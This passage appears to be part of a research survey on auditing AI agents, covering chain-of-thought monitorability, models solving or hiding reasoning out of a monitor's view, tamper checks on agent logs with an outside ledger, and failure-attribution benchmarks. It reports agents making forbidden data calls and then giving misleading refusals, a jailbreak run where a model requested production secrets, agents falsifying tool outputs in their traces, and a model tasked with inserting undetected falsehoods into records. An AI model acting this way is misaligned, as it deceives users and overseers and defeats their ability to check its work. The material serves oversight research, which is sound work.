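Given the order of events, some of these cases could have a fairly innocent explanation, which is that the agent opened the data, saw what it was and then declined to pass it on. Opening the data could still be a privacy breach, and a closing message that says only that the agent must protect the data would hide that breach. The counts are also inexact, because the rules for forbidden calls wrongly flagged 3.8% of legitimate requests, and 14% for DeepSeek.

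These results concern what the agent told the user, which is easier to check against tool calls than private reasoning. The agent was often more candid in its private reasoning. In 222 of 254 runs where Claude made a forbidden call, a keyword search classified the reasoning as acknowledging the risk before the call. Cartagena and Teixeira treat this classification as exploratory and do not know its error rate.

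In one of these runs, the user asked the model to play an "evil confidant" who ignores security policy. In its reasoning, the model recognized the manipulation and resolved not to bypass any security measures. It then argued that the tools' own access controls could determine what the user was allowed to see, and requested four production secrets, including a database password.

This text gives an investigator a useful lead. The tool calls alone would suggest that the model fell for the trick, but the reasoning suggests that it recognised the trick and left the decision to another part of the system. These problems need different fixes. The text doesn't establish whether the argument about access controls drove the calls, but an investigator could test this by telling the model that the tools have no such controls.

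### How much reasoning text helps a monitor

A monitor needs only enough signs of trouble to raise an alarm, not a full explanation of each action, so reasoning that omits many causes can still be worth reading. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) took this view in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper with authors from across the field. They called reasoning text a promising but imperfect and fragile source for monitors, which developers could lose through their own design choices.

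OpenAI's main contribution is a set of tests by Guan and colleagues (2025), who found that monitors with access to the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), which reuses six of the tests on 12 models, explains the three types:

- *Intervention tests* plant an outside influence and ask whether the monitor can detect it from the reasoning.
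- *Process tests* ask whether the reasoning reveals the steps that the task requires.
- *Outcome-property tests* ask whether the monitor can predict some property of the final response.

The monitor does not see the final answer. For intervention and outcome tests, the score is the geometric mean of two rates:

score = √(sensitivity × specificity)

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the monitor flags, and specificity is the share of other cases that it does not flag. A monitor that flags everything has a specificity of zero, so it scores zero.

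Intervention tests are closest to the auditor's problem, because the other two can give high scores to reasoning that doesn't show what caused the action. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind measured two properties of this kind: *legibility*, whether a person can follow the reasoning, and *coverage*, whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same output. Several frontier models did well on both when working on hard problems. But a line such as "Using the table: hinge 4.20, bracket 18.00, bolt 9.50" would be legible and would give anyone enough to write the script, without showing whether the model overlooked the note about boxes or read it and decided against it. Emmons and colleagues present their measures as a complement to stress tests against models that try to evade monitoring.

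The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests frontier models before release, published the most recent measurements on 2 December 2026. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, concludes that many of the properties monitors depend on are weakening, some of them faster than AISI had anticipated. It follows AISI's May 2026 report *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, which drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight was likely to change.

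One of its tests measures how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing out any steps. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested earlier was about 6 minutes.

That result bears on METR's argument. If models write out their reasoning when a task is too hard to do otherwise, then as they become more capable, the text is dependable for fewer tasks, without any obvious sign of the change. Very few single steps in ordinary office work would take a strong student 40 minutes, and the price-list decision was below even the old limit.

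AISI also told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. As 凤凰网 notes, the models were explicitly instructed to do this, and the report has no figures on how often anything similar happens in real use. *The First Few Tokens Matter* reports that, across 12 models, the link between control over reasoning and ease of monitoring depended on the type of control (adding content, changing the style or suppressing something) and on the test used to measure monitoring. A model that can censor its reasoning on request is therefore not necessarily harder to monitor in every respect.

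Unlike a live monitor, an auditor has time to read everything and knows the outcome, so the auditor can search for one topic instead of watching for any kind of trouble. But the auditor also needs to learn from the text what the model had noticed. A monitor has done its job if it stops the script because the units look doubtful, whether or not the model had noticed the problem too.

### Reading a model's internal activity

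If models write out less of their reasoning, the remaining way to study it is to look inside the model. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives this as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has turned towards near-term safety work. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

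Another reason is that after an incident, the people investigating it want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted and which parts of its context drove the decision. Anthropic has used interpretability to investigate recent cases, including cyberattacks by AI systems on real targets.

One of the team's tools, the *Jacobian lens*, translates a language model's internal activity into words that indicate the concepts the model represents. The model passes its input through a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers. A Jacobian describes how much each number in one place changes when a number somewhere else changes slightly. The lens averages Jacobians over many positions in text to get a single rule for translating a middle layer's numbers into words.

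Some positions in the text add noise to the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved lens that sorts the activity into clusters, fits a separate Jacobian to each, and learns how much weight to give them. In practice, the weighting mostly discards clusters that give poor readings. In their tests, the new lens more reliably found the intermediate facts that a model used in its reasoning. They ask readers to treat the result like preliminary experiments that a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

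Such a lens, applied to the price list, might show whether anything like "box" or "ten" was active as the model wrote 18.00. A clear reading would be evidence that the model had registered the note, even if its written reasoning didn't mention it, but not that the note affected the price. Testing that would require changing the internal activity and seeing whether the price changed, which is the same test as before, applied inside the model instead of to its context.

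The analyst also needs the model's parameters, the exact version that ran, and everything in its context, including the raw reasoning that the customer never received. With a closed model, only the provider has all of these, so the customer would have to rely on the provider to investigate its own product. Lindsey's team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary safeguard, although Anthropic already uses monitors based on them.

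### What reasoning text can settle for the auditor

Tool calls and the database are better evidence of what an agent did than its reasoning text, which adds little. An agent's words can be very misleading, as in the runs where models made a forbidden call and then wrote a refusal. The same caution applies to the intent fields that agents fill in under some log formats.

Written reasoning is more useful for establishing what was in the context, but only when it mentions the information. If the reasoning refers to boxes of ten, the note almost certainly reached the model, because the model is unlikely to invent that detail. The note may still have been in the context even if the reasoning doesn't mention boxes.

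An auditor needs the original reasoning text to see exactly what reasons the agent gave, because a summary is someone else's account of them.

It is hardest to determine which information changed the action, and success depends largely on what the text happens to contain. Suppose the provider released the full reasoning and it included the sentence "The note gives box prices, but the instruction says to enter them exactly as shown." A model that had overlooked the note could not have written that, so the company could rule out that history. It would have good reason to suspect its instruction, and could confirm the suspicion by rerunning the task with different instructions and table layouts. If the reasoning contained only the three prices, both histories would remain possible. The company could still do the reruns and rewrite the instruction if they showed that it often causes the error,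 but it might never find out whether the instruction caused this one.

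## Experiments on checking a record for gaps and alterations

Rerunning the price-list task helps only if the company knows what the model received and did the first time. The company relies on a log its own harness wrote for this information. An auditor who doubts the log can verify its hashes, read it closely, or compare it with another record of the same run. Dai and colleagues tried all three in *Hearsay* (September 2026, revised in November).

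### The runs and the readers

Dai and colleagues ran five open-source coding harnesses (aider, cline, mini-SWE-agent, opencode and SWE-agent) on fourteen programming tasks, limiting each run to seven minutes. Eight tasks recreate faults from production systems in small repositories with made-up data. In one, a "dry run" option writes changes when it should make none. The other six come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in open-source Python projects.

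The 140 primary runs used Claude Sonnet 5, with two runs for each task on each harness. Another 140 runs used DeepSeek V4 Pro, and 84 runs on three of the harnesses used GPT-5.5. The researchers fixed their checking rules for the GPT-5.5 runs in advance.

Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro then read the records as auditors. They listed the agent's steps, identified the fault in the code, and judged whether the agent had fixed it and whether anyone had altered the record, citing passages as evidence. Thirty-three volunteers did parts of the same work. Readers also received two files from outside the harness: the failing test's output from before the run, and the final changes to the code.

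Fixed rules label each cited passage by who wrote it, regardless of what the reader believes about it. A citation counts as *corroborated* if it points to tool output or outside material rather than the agent's own narration. It counts as *witnessed* only if the harness did not write the cited passage. Five people checked 100 of these labels and agreed with 82. Most disagreements were about passages they could not find.

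### Sixteen frameworks with one writer

Dai and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 inspect the source code of sixteen deployed agent frameworks, including Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenHands, for a tamper-evident record that an outsider can check against something the framework did not write. None had one. Three had an append-only audit log, but an outsider can rely on it only by trusting the framework.

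On a finer scale, fourteen frameworks are at the lowest level, which covers those that keep no lasting record of a session and those that rewrite or delete the record in normal operation. Aider and DeepSeek's harness are one level higher because they keep their own append-only records. The next level requires a second writer outside the framework, and no framework reaches it.

A DeepSeek model repeated the inspection and also found no qualifying record. Two people re-judged 33 of the inspection's other findings and agreed with 26, just under the 80% target, but none of the 33 concerned tamper-evident records, so the only evidence for this result is two models' reading of the code. The result is probably right, since an outside recorder would be hard to overlook in a codebase. But the inspection excluded Claude Code, whose source is not public, and it could not cover recorders that a company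 installs around a framework.

### Records that were wrong by accident

SWE-agent's saved records had unintended gaps. In the 28 GPT-5.5 runs, the model sent 412 tool calls through SWE-agent, and 37 of them, from 19 runs, are missing from the records. Of the missing calls, 21 came in replies containing several calls, which SWE-agent rejects and leaves out of the record. Another 14 included a timeout setting that GPT-5.5 adds and SWE-agent rejects. The other two are unexplained. The rejection messages appeared in the model's next request but not in the saved record.

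Because SWE-agent never ran the rejected calls, an auditor loses little information about what changed on the machine, but can't see what the model tried to do or what was in its context. The size of the gap also depends on the model. Across 365 unaltered records from all three sets of runs, an automatic check found 33 with a dropped or mislabelled entry that would mislead a reader. SWE-agent wrote 31 of them: 4 with Claude, 12 with DeepSeek and 15 with GPT-5.5. The true number is a little higher, because the check caught only 15 of the 19 incomplete GPT-5.5 records.

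A record can also gain entries by accident. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) examined public records from HAL, a leaderboard that tests agents on simulated airline customer service. To score a run, the grading code carries out the correct actions in the same environment the agent used. The environment appends every action to a single list, and HAL saved that list as the agent's actions. Liu compared the records with HAL's raw logs and found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 records. In 58 of them, the agent had made no tool calls, yet the record contained the full sequence of correct actions.

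The grader's actions are usually at the end of a record, but in some records they are in the middle, followed by a closing message. An auditor who knew about the problem would therefore miss some of them by trimming only the end. HAL's maintainers reproduced the error and posted a warning in October 2026, but did not change the archive. The raw logs Liu used came from the same project, so they were not an independent record, but they were enough to expose the mistake because nobody was trying to hide it.

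Agents able to influence their own traces have also deliberately falsified them. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports false tool outputs in more than 7% of about 1,300 transcripts from one incident.

### What readers can tell from the record alone

The table gives the results for the primary runs.

| Reader | Named the fault | Flagged altered copies | Flagged clean copies | Citations it called corroborated | Citations the rules called corroborated |
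|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 49% | 5% | 87% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 85% | 42% | 96% | 41% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 49% | 20% | 94% | 48% |
| Human panel | 11 of 14 runs | 37% | 10% | Not measured | Not measured |

The records are clearly useful for naming the fault, because the models named it in only 3% to 17% of runs when they had just the final code. (Finding the step where an agent went wrong is a separate task, which the next section covers.) The exact percentages with the records are less certain, because they depend on the majority verdict of three grading models. The strictest grader alone would have put the models at 49% to 72%. Some of the runs Claude read were also driven by its own model, though it did nearly as well on the others, with 83% for DeepSeek's runs and 88% for GPT-5.5's.

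In another test, the models did not get the harness's record. They got the sandbox's own log of processes and files, the terminal output and the two outside files, and still named the fault in 70% to 86% of runs.

For the alteration test, a script made 115 altered copies of records. It removed an entry in 46, rewrote one in 28 and added one in 41. The researchers revised the script until Claude, shown both copies side by side, could pick the altered one only 57.5% of the time, which is close to guessing. DeepSeek later did so 61% of the time, so the script probably still left some traces.

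False alarms matter as much as detections. If 100 of an auditor's 1,000 records had been altered, then at the rates in the table Claude would flag 49 altered records and 47 clean ones. Gemini would flag 85 altered records and 375 clean ones, so more than four-fifths of its flags would be false. Some of these false alarms came from the study's own method: the researchers had shortened some records by replacing repeated text with placeholders, which raised Gemini's false-alarm rate by about ten points.

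All three models overrated their evidence. The share of citations they called corroborated was higher than the share that qualified under the rules, by 18 percentage points for Claude, 46 for DeepSeek and 55 for Gemini. Dai and colleagues predicted that the gap would recur in the GPT-5.5 runs, and Claude's gap in those runs was 30 points. The rules are also generous, since they accept tool output that the harness itself recorded. Only 16% to 22% of the citations pointed to text from outside the harness, partly because the design gave readers just two outside files to cite.

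In these tests the script altered copies after the run, but a harness can also write a false record itself. Dai and colleagues modified aider to do so in 28 runs. It omitted the model's first reply in 14 runs, and in the other 14 it added a closing statement that the agent had rerun the whole test suite and every test had passed. The record's hash chain still verified in all 28 runs, as the proofs about integrity and completeness imply.

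They then asked Claude directly whether each record was a faithful account. Claude rejected all 14 records that contained the false statement, probably because they had no output from the supposed test run. But it rejected 7 of the 14 with a missing reply and 5 of 13 honest ones, too small a difference to be useful. DeepSeek rejected 11 of 14 honest records and only 8 of 14 with a missing reply. The wording of the question also mattered. When they had asked Claude only to explain what happened in the run, it quoted the false statement as the agent's own report all 14 times.

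### How the outside ledger works

The alternative to reading a record more carefully is to keep an independent one that neither the agent nor its harness controls. Dai and colleagues built such a record, which they call a ledger, around model calls and actions on the machine, neither of which a coding harness can avoid.

1. A proxy between the harness and the model logs every request and every reply.
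2. A recorder in the sandbox logs every process that starts and every file that changes. A later version also logs each process's exit code, the number with which a program reports success or failure.
3. Another program copies the harness's record as the harness writes it, so any later edit is visible.
4. All of this goes into an append-only, hash-chained database outside the harness, and a public service timestamps the newest entry.
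5. After the run, a script splits the harness's record into units. A unit is one piece of model text, one set of tool arguments or one tool output.
6. The script looks for each unit of the ledger in the record, and then for each unit of the record in the ledger.

If L is the set of units in the ledger, R the set in the record, and E the set of units that the harness may legitimately write itself, then

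omissions = L \ R

additions = R \ (L ∪ E),

where the backslash means "the items in the first set that are not in the second". A rewritten entry counts as an addition, because its new wording never passed between the harness and the model.

The Agent Execution Record's interceptors log tool requests, shell commands and files, and the ledger also holds the text sent to and from the model. Comparing the two exposes discrepancies without a reader having to judge which account is more plausible. If someone changed 18.00 to 1.80 in the price-list company's saved script, the new version would appear as an addition. If the harness failed to log a second script, the model's call would appear as an omission.

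The proxy adds only about a millisecond to each model call. The ledger has to hold about 1.08 times as much data as the record it checks, although the version the researchers built took 2.78 times as much.

The method requires that the harness cannot bypass the recorders. In the GPT-5.5 runs, Dai and colleagues gave the harness a network whose only exit was the proxy, and no outside connection succeeded. This suits a coding task, but the price-list agent also has to reach a supplier's website, a database and a mail server, and each route would need its own recorder.

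### How well the comparison worked

| Runs | How the check ran | Alterations reported | Clean records flagged as having additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, five harnesses | Altered copy next to its original | 98 of 115 | Not applicable |
| DeepSeek, five harnesses | One record at a time | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115, or 37 without later exemptions |
| GPT-5.5, three harnesses | One record at a time, all rules fixed first | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
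| GPT-5.5, cline and opencode, added later | The same fixed rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The third row is the best evidence, because an auditor also has a single record and can't adjust the rules after seeing it. The check reported all 19 added entries, 16 of 17 rewrites and 29 of 30 omissions. It also reported missing entries in 15 of the 84 clean records, but these were real gaps left by SWE-agent, not false alarms. To test whether the rules were too lax to find anything, the researchers compared 199 clean records with the ledger of a run on a different task, and the check flagged every one. There were no false alarms in the 84 clean records, but the sample is so small that the true rate could be 3% or 4%, even if the runs were independent.

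Harnesses write some text to the record that never reaches the model, and the check will report this text as an addition unless a rule exempts it. The second row shows the results with only the exemptions the researchers had named beforehand. The check flagged 37 of the 115 clean records, 27 of them from SWE-agent, mostly because a run's last tool output stays in the record but never goes back to the model. The researchers had exempted this output for one harness and then had to extend the exemption to two more. A company that adopted a new harness could expect similar false alarms until someone had worked through a batch of clean records from that harness.

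Exemptions also create places to hide a change. In one of the two alterations missed in the third row, the script had changed FAILED to PASSED in a run's last tool output, which the rules exempt. In one of the misses on cline, the check flagged a false test result, but an exemption for shortened outputs cancelled the finding. Both misses on opencode were changes to a display copy of a file, which no rule covers. The researchers also had to correct the opencode results afterward, because the scoring script they had committed to could not read opencode's exported database properly and credited the check with catching 3 of 8 omissions. With the export decoded, the check had caught all 8. Under the original script, the last row of the table would read 47 of 56.

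Dai and colleagues also gave a DeepSeek model the rules, the exemptions and the ledger entries, and asked it to add a falsehood to each of 100 records without setting off the check. All 65 attempts that used new text failed. The other 35 repeated something genuine from the same run, and all succeeded, because the check tests only whether a unit is in the ledger, not how many times. After the first 50 attempts, the researchers wrote a stricter rule that lets each ledger entry account for only one unit in the record. It caught all 50 attempts in the second round, but it also flagged 2 of 21 clean cline records.

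A log of model traffic can't expose a false record if the harness gives the model the same false information, which is why activity on the machine should be recorded as well as the conversation. The researchers tested this by changing a failed test to a pass before the result reached either the model or the record. In the 11 runs with a failure to conceal, both the record and the traffic log contained the false pass. Checking the test process's exit code revealed the change in all 11 runs and raised no alarms in 14 ordinary runs.

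Whoever runs the ledger could still rewrite it. Dai and colleagues checked theirs against the copies kept by the model's provider, and all 708 calls from the three-harness GPT-5.5 runs matched exactly. The provider returned only 72% of the calls for cline and 74% for opencode. A full check therefore requires a provider that stores complete copies, and the auditor has to request them before the provider deletes them.

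### What a second record leaves unknown

Recorders that run below the level of the agent can capture much more detail about a single logged action. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) recorded the system calls (requests that programs make to the operating system) and network traffic of a Codex agent and every program it started. In one run, the agent checked a bibliography for fake citations. Its trace contains one piece of code that looks up seven titles, while the outside log contains 35 connections to Crossref, a database of publications. In a constructed attack, the trace would show one script that finished successfully, while the system calls would show the script opening the user's private keys and connecting to an unfamiliar server.

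Bühler and colleagues describe this evidence as complete at the boundary of the operating system, but their recorder covers only one machine, starts after the setup steps and stops before the results are collected. Like the Agent Execution Record's interceptors, it would miss changes inside a remote database. It would also miss a search that runs on the model provider's servers. Hearsay's ledger has the same limits, except that its proxy would hold whatever account of the search the provider sent back. If an event reaches neither the harness's record nor the second recorder, the two can agree even though both are incomplete.

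The outside log is also of little help in working out why an agent acted. When Bühler and colleagues had two people review runs for activity unrelated to the task, the reviewers went back to the agent's own trace whenever its intent was unclear. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) make the same point in *AgentSight*, writing that system-level logs lack "the why behind the what". Their system tries to supply the missing reasons by intercepting the model's messages and matching them to events on the machine. It matches them using the parent-child links between processes, a time window of 100 to 500 milliseconds, and any file names or commands that appear in both. A second model then reads the combined log and explains what looks suspicious.

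The system can connect a command to the model reply that led to it, which helps when many programs run at once. It doesn't explain why the model wrote that reply, because the intercepted messages are the agent's own words and contain no more of its reasoning than the customer can see. Zheng and colleagues tested the system in three case studies but did not measure how often its explanations were right.

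Giving readers the ledger did not help them much either. In the primary runs, it changed the share of faults each model named by about two points or less. Claude's corroborated share rose by 5 points in those runs and fell by 1 in the GPT-5.5 runs. Most of what the models cited from the ledger was the agent's own narration, and an outside copy of that narration proves only that the agent wrote it. Dai and colleagues did not test whether readers with the ledger would notice more alterations, so the ledger has been shown to help only in the mechanical comparison.

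In the price list example, the harness's log might not show whether the note about boxes of ten was in the model's context, but the ledger would, because it includes the proxy's copy of the model's second request. If the note was there, the ledger could not show whether the model overlooked it or overruled it. Both histories would leave the same entries, so the same-records lemma would apply.

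## Experiments on finding the step that caused a failure

The faulty step in the price-list run is easy to find because only one script wrote to the database. It is harder to find in longer runs, where an early mistake may not show until much later. The failed runs that Canale and Soulis (2026) used in *ReplayRCA* had 66 steps on average. Researchers use the term *failure attribution* for identifying the responsible agent and the earliest decisive step in a failed run. Most benchmarks for this use multi-agent systems, in which several models with different roles share a task. Often one model, the orchestrator, plans the work and instructs others that browse the web or write code.

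### What makes a step decisive

Who&When, the benchmark that most later work builds on, treats a step as decisive if replacing the agent's wrong action there with a correct one would have made the run succeed. The corrected run never took place, so for most benchmarks somebody read the original log and judged whether it would have succeeded.

The definition can fail when a run contains more than one mistake. Suppose a longer version of the price-list task counts as a success only if every price is right and the announcement stays inside the company. At step 4, the agent enters the wrong price for the bracket, 18.00. At step 7, it makes an unrelated mistake by sending the announcement to the customer mailing list.

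| Step 4 (price) | Step 7 (email) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Failure |
| Corrected | Wrong | Failure |
| Wrong | Corrected | Failure |
| Corrected | Corrected | Success |

Either mistake alone would cause the failure, so correcting only one doesn't prevent it, and neither step is decisive under the definition. An annotator who had to pick one would probably choose step 4 because it came first. A company that relied on that label would fix the pricing mistake but keep emailing its customers.

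Conversely, *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports failures that any one of several different edits could repair. In these cases, the "earliest" criterion selects one of several workable repairs.

Other benchmarks define the decisive step differently. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. If a second agent was supposed to check the price script before it ran but let it through, the decisive step under this definition would be the check, because the run could still have been saved until then. Under Who&When's definition, it would be writing the script.

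In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) computed the step that caused each failure instead of asking annotators to identify it. Their customer-service tasks have known correct actions, so they could search each failed run for the first database change after which those actions no longer led to the right result. Only 66 of 596 failures contained such a change. In the rest, the agent could still have reached the goal when it stopped, and by convention they labeled that stopping point as the cause.

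### Who&When and its labels

Who&When appeared in May 2025 with 184 failed runs. Of these, 126 came from automatically assembled teams of agents and 58 from hand-built systems, whose logs are about three times as long. Several annotators read each log and settled their disagreements by discussion. The benchmark tested three ways of prompting a model to do the same job:

- *All-at-once* gives the model the whole log and asks for the agent and the step.
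- *Step-by-step* reveals the log gradually and asks at each point whether the decisive mistake has occurred.
- *Binary search* asks which half of the log contains the mistake, then halves that part again until one step is left.

According to figures that Chen and colleagues cite, all-at-once prompting identified the right agent in 51% to 54% of cases but the right step in only about 13%. Step-by-step prompting found the right step more often. Naagarajan and Streif give the original step accuracy as 25.5% on the automated runs and 8.8% on the hand-built ones.

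Some of this poor performance came from the prompts. Ma and colleagues numbered the steps in the log and added a short reminder of the annotators' guidance, and GPT-4o's step accuracy on the hand-built runs rose from 6% to 24%.

The labels were also unreliable. Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 of the hand-built cases and considered the label uncertain in 14. Nine of those 14 contained several attempts at the task, each with its own mistakes, and in seven of the 14 they saw no clear error at the labelled step. GPT-5 matched the label in 53% of the cases they considered certain and 7% of the uncertain ones. An answer marked wrong on this benchmark may therefore be a reasonable reading of an ambiguous run.

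*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) argues that disagreement over which steps are at fault is genuine and that benchmarks should keep it. Three screened experts marked every step they considered faulty in 289 logs, and they disagreed about which steps those were in up to about 60% of cases. For example, one expert might expect an agent to search the web first, while another sees nothing wrong with starting in code. Chen and colleagues' annotators had full traces and could choose only one step, and their first-round agreement on steps was 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

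### Progress since 2025

Who&When's logs contain what each agent wrote but not the full context it received. In April 2026, Chen and colleagues measured how much this matters, using 220 failed runs with complete inputs. A model that could search the full trace identified the right agent in 66% of cases and the right step in 30%. With only the agents' outputs, those figures fell to 54% and 17%. Withholding the inputs lowered accuracy more than withholding the description of the system. This is a good reason to store the context, which OpenTelemetry's default settings leave out.

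Even with full traces, early mistakes were hard to find. In Magentic-One, one of the three systems, step accuracy was 8% for mistakes in the first third of a run and 52% for mistakes in the last third.

Long logs are part of the problem, since an early mistake can spoil dozens of later steps, which then distract the reader from it. In *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) shorten the log before a model reads it. Their filter learns from successful runs what ordinary steps look like, scores each step of a failed run by how much it differs from them, and keeps the most unusual 20%, along with the steps that called them and the steps they called. Adding the filter to CORRECT, an existing prompting method, raised agent accuracy on Who&When from 62.5% to 72.3% and step accuracy from 41.9% to 50.0%. With the filter, step accuracy was 58.7% on the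 automated runs and 31.0% on the hand-built ones. An unusual step isn't necessarily wrong, and the researchers use the scores only to select what the model reads.

In October 2026, Zheng, Wu and colleagues tested whether a model's internal activity contains information about the faulty step that its answer lacks (*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*). They trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that read this activity at the end of each step. With Qwen 7B, a small open-weight model, the best prompt found the faulty step in 14% of the automated runs, while the probe found it in 48%. When they fed a similar internal signal into the parts of the model that write the answer, the model's own accuracy rose to 30%.

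The comparison favours the probes somewhat, because they learned from labelled Who&When runs and the prompted models did not. Some of what the probes learned may be specific to that benchmark. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which small models trained on one benchmark's labels scored almost 100% by learning to spot where the agent's reasoning stopped. When the researchers added more reasoning after that point, accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points.

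Another October method, SOAP, learns from failed runs whose faulty step nobody has labelled. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, built it around the observation that later steps often look worse than the original error. In one Who&When run, a wrong click at step 12 landed the browser on an irrelevant page, and the agent spent the following steps trying to recover. SOAP gives each step i a score for how abnormal it looks, S(i), and then adds some of the abnormality of the steps that came after it:

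final score(i) = S(i) + γ · B(i).

B(i) is the average score of the later steps, weighted by an analysing model's attention to step i when it processes them. The constant γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much blame is passed back to earlier steps. SOAP needs no step labels for training, but the researchers used a labelled fifth of the runs to choose γ and other settings.

| Step accuracy on Who&When | Automated runs | Hand-built runs |
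|---|---|---|
| Always naming the same position, without reading | 16% (first step) | 12% (last step) |
| Original benchmark, 2025 | 25.5% | 8.8% |
| CORRECT with the filter (Zhang and colleagues) | 58.7% | 31.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, prompted directly (Zheng and colleagues) | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, prompted directly (Zheng and colleagues) | 46.0% | 39.3% |
| SOAP with a 9-billion-parameter model (Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues) | 47.6% | 34.5% |

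Results have clearly improved since 2025, and much of the improvement seems to come from better models, because recent models with a plain prompt do about as well as the specialised methods. The order of the last four rows means little because the test sets are small. Zheng and colleagues' percentages imply sets of 63 and 28 runs, so one run in the smaller, hand-built set changes a score by 3.6 points.

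### Why the scores do not compare

CORRECT's results vary widely between papers. It scored 51.6% on the automated runs in Zhang and colleagues' tests and between 15% and 29% in Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues'. The two teams used different underlying models. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues also tested on half of the runs and never supplied the correct answer to the original task. Supplying that answer raised step accuracy by about four points in Chen and colleagues' tests.

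Comparisons between datasets are worse, because the labels are produced in different ways. Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) made the 12,326 failures in *Who&When Pro* by replaying the start of a successful run and then injecting one error, so they know where they put the error. For *ReCast* (2026), three AI models voted on the faulty step in 1,496 failures, and people reviewed the 384 cases without a consensus. A method that scores well on labels chosen by models may partly be reproducing the models' shared mistakes.

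Injected errors also differ from natural ones. *Auditing Failure Attribution* reports that a classifier reading one turn at a time tied with GPT-4.1 on AFTraj, a dataset that mixes the two. The classifier did better than GPT-4.1 on the injected errors and worse on the natural failures, so which one scores higher overall depends on the mix.

The position of the decisive step can also inflate scores. On three of the splits that Naagarajan and Streif built, a rule that always names the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time, since that is usually where the agent gave up. On failures where replay could confirm the decisive step, the rule did little better than chance. They recommend reporting how far a method beats the best rule based only on position.

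### Editing a step and running it again

All the methods in the table produce a hypothesis from a finished log. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that reading a log cannot distinguish a cause of the failure from something that merely occurred in the same run. They cite a study of 150 traces which found that skipped or faulty checks were also frequent in successful runs, so an auditor who finds a missing check in a failed run cannot assume it caused the failure.

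DoVer tests a hypothesis about which step caused a failure by editing that step and rerunning the system from there. A model divides the log into attempts, proposes a faulty step in each, and writes an edit to the orchestrator's plan or to an instruction the orchestrator gave another agent. The system returns to its saved state just before that step, applies the edit and continues. Ma and colleagues run the system three times with each edit. They count the hypothesis as validated if at least two runs succeed, and as refuted if the agents mostly follow the edit but make little or no progress.

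In one refuted case, the task was to find a train's scheduled arrival time, and the hypothesis was that the browsing agent had failed to open a data file. This sounded reasonable, but the rerun showed it was wrong. The edit added an instruction to open the file. The agent did so and the run still failed, because the agent had already opened that file the first time.

Many reruns are inconclusive. Of 99 edits to runs on the harder research questions, 57 were inconclusive, often because the agents could not carry out the edit. For example, one browsing agent was told to jump to the bottom of an article but had no tool for doing so. Of the other edits, 16 validated the hypothesis, 5 partly validated it and 21 refuted it. On easier questions, 18 of 63 edits were inconclusive. DoVer's developers also had to collect new failures for these tests, because Who&When's published logs lack the saved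 state needed to replay them.

A successful edit shows that changing the step can make the run succeed. It does not quite show that the step caused the failure, because the edit may have given the agent help it did not originally have, or the agent may have done better just because it had a second try. An agent with a 20% chance of succeeding on any retry would pass DoVer's two-out-of-three test by luck about 10% of the time.

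Canale and Soulis control for both problems in a simulated back office. The diagnosing model can replace only one action, and the software strips out free text that might carry hints to the agent. They then compare five continuations from the new action with five from the agent's original action, restarted in the same way:

repair score = share of successes with the new action − share with the original action.

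If four of five runs succeed with the new action and one of five succeeds with the original, the score is 60 percentage points. Over 62 failures, the best of 13 models averaged 51.3 points, though the differences between models were too small to rank them reliably. For 5 of the failures, no model found a repair that worked. Canale and Soulis caution that an effective repair need not be at the earliest cause of the failure.

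Their test cases are failures that recur. They discarded any run that the agent often completed after a restart, because there would be little left to repair. An auditor also has to examine failures that rarely recur. If the agent gets the bracket price wrong only once in fifty runs, it will get it right in nearly every rerun whatever the auditor changes, so the auditor will learn very little about that one run from the reruns.

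### Random outputs and a changed world

Models choose their words partly at random, and repeating a rerun many times does not remove every effect of that. Shah (2026) points out in *Causal Agent Replay* that redrawing one step also redraws every random step after it. In the example with two mistakes, suppose the auditor corrects the price at step 4 and lets the agent continue. The agent may now happen to send the email to the right people at step 7, and the run succeeds. Step 4 would get all the credit, although the success also depended on the new draw at step 7. Shah's method includes a way to share credit between steps that interact, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that Shah has validated it only on two artificial models.

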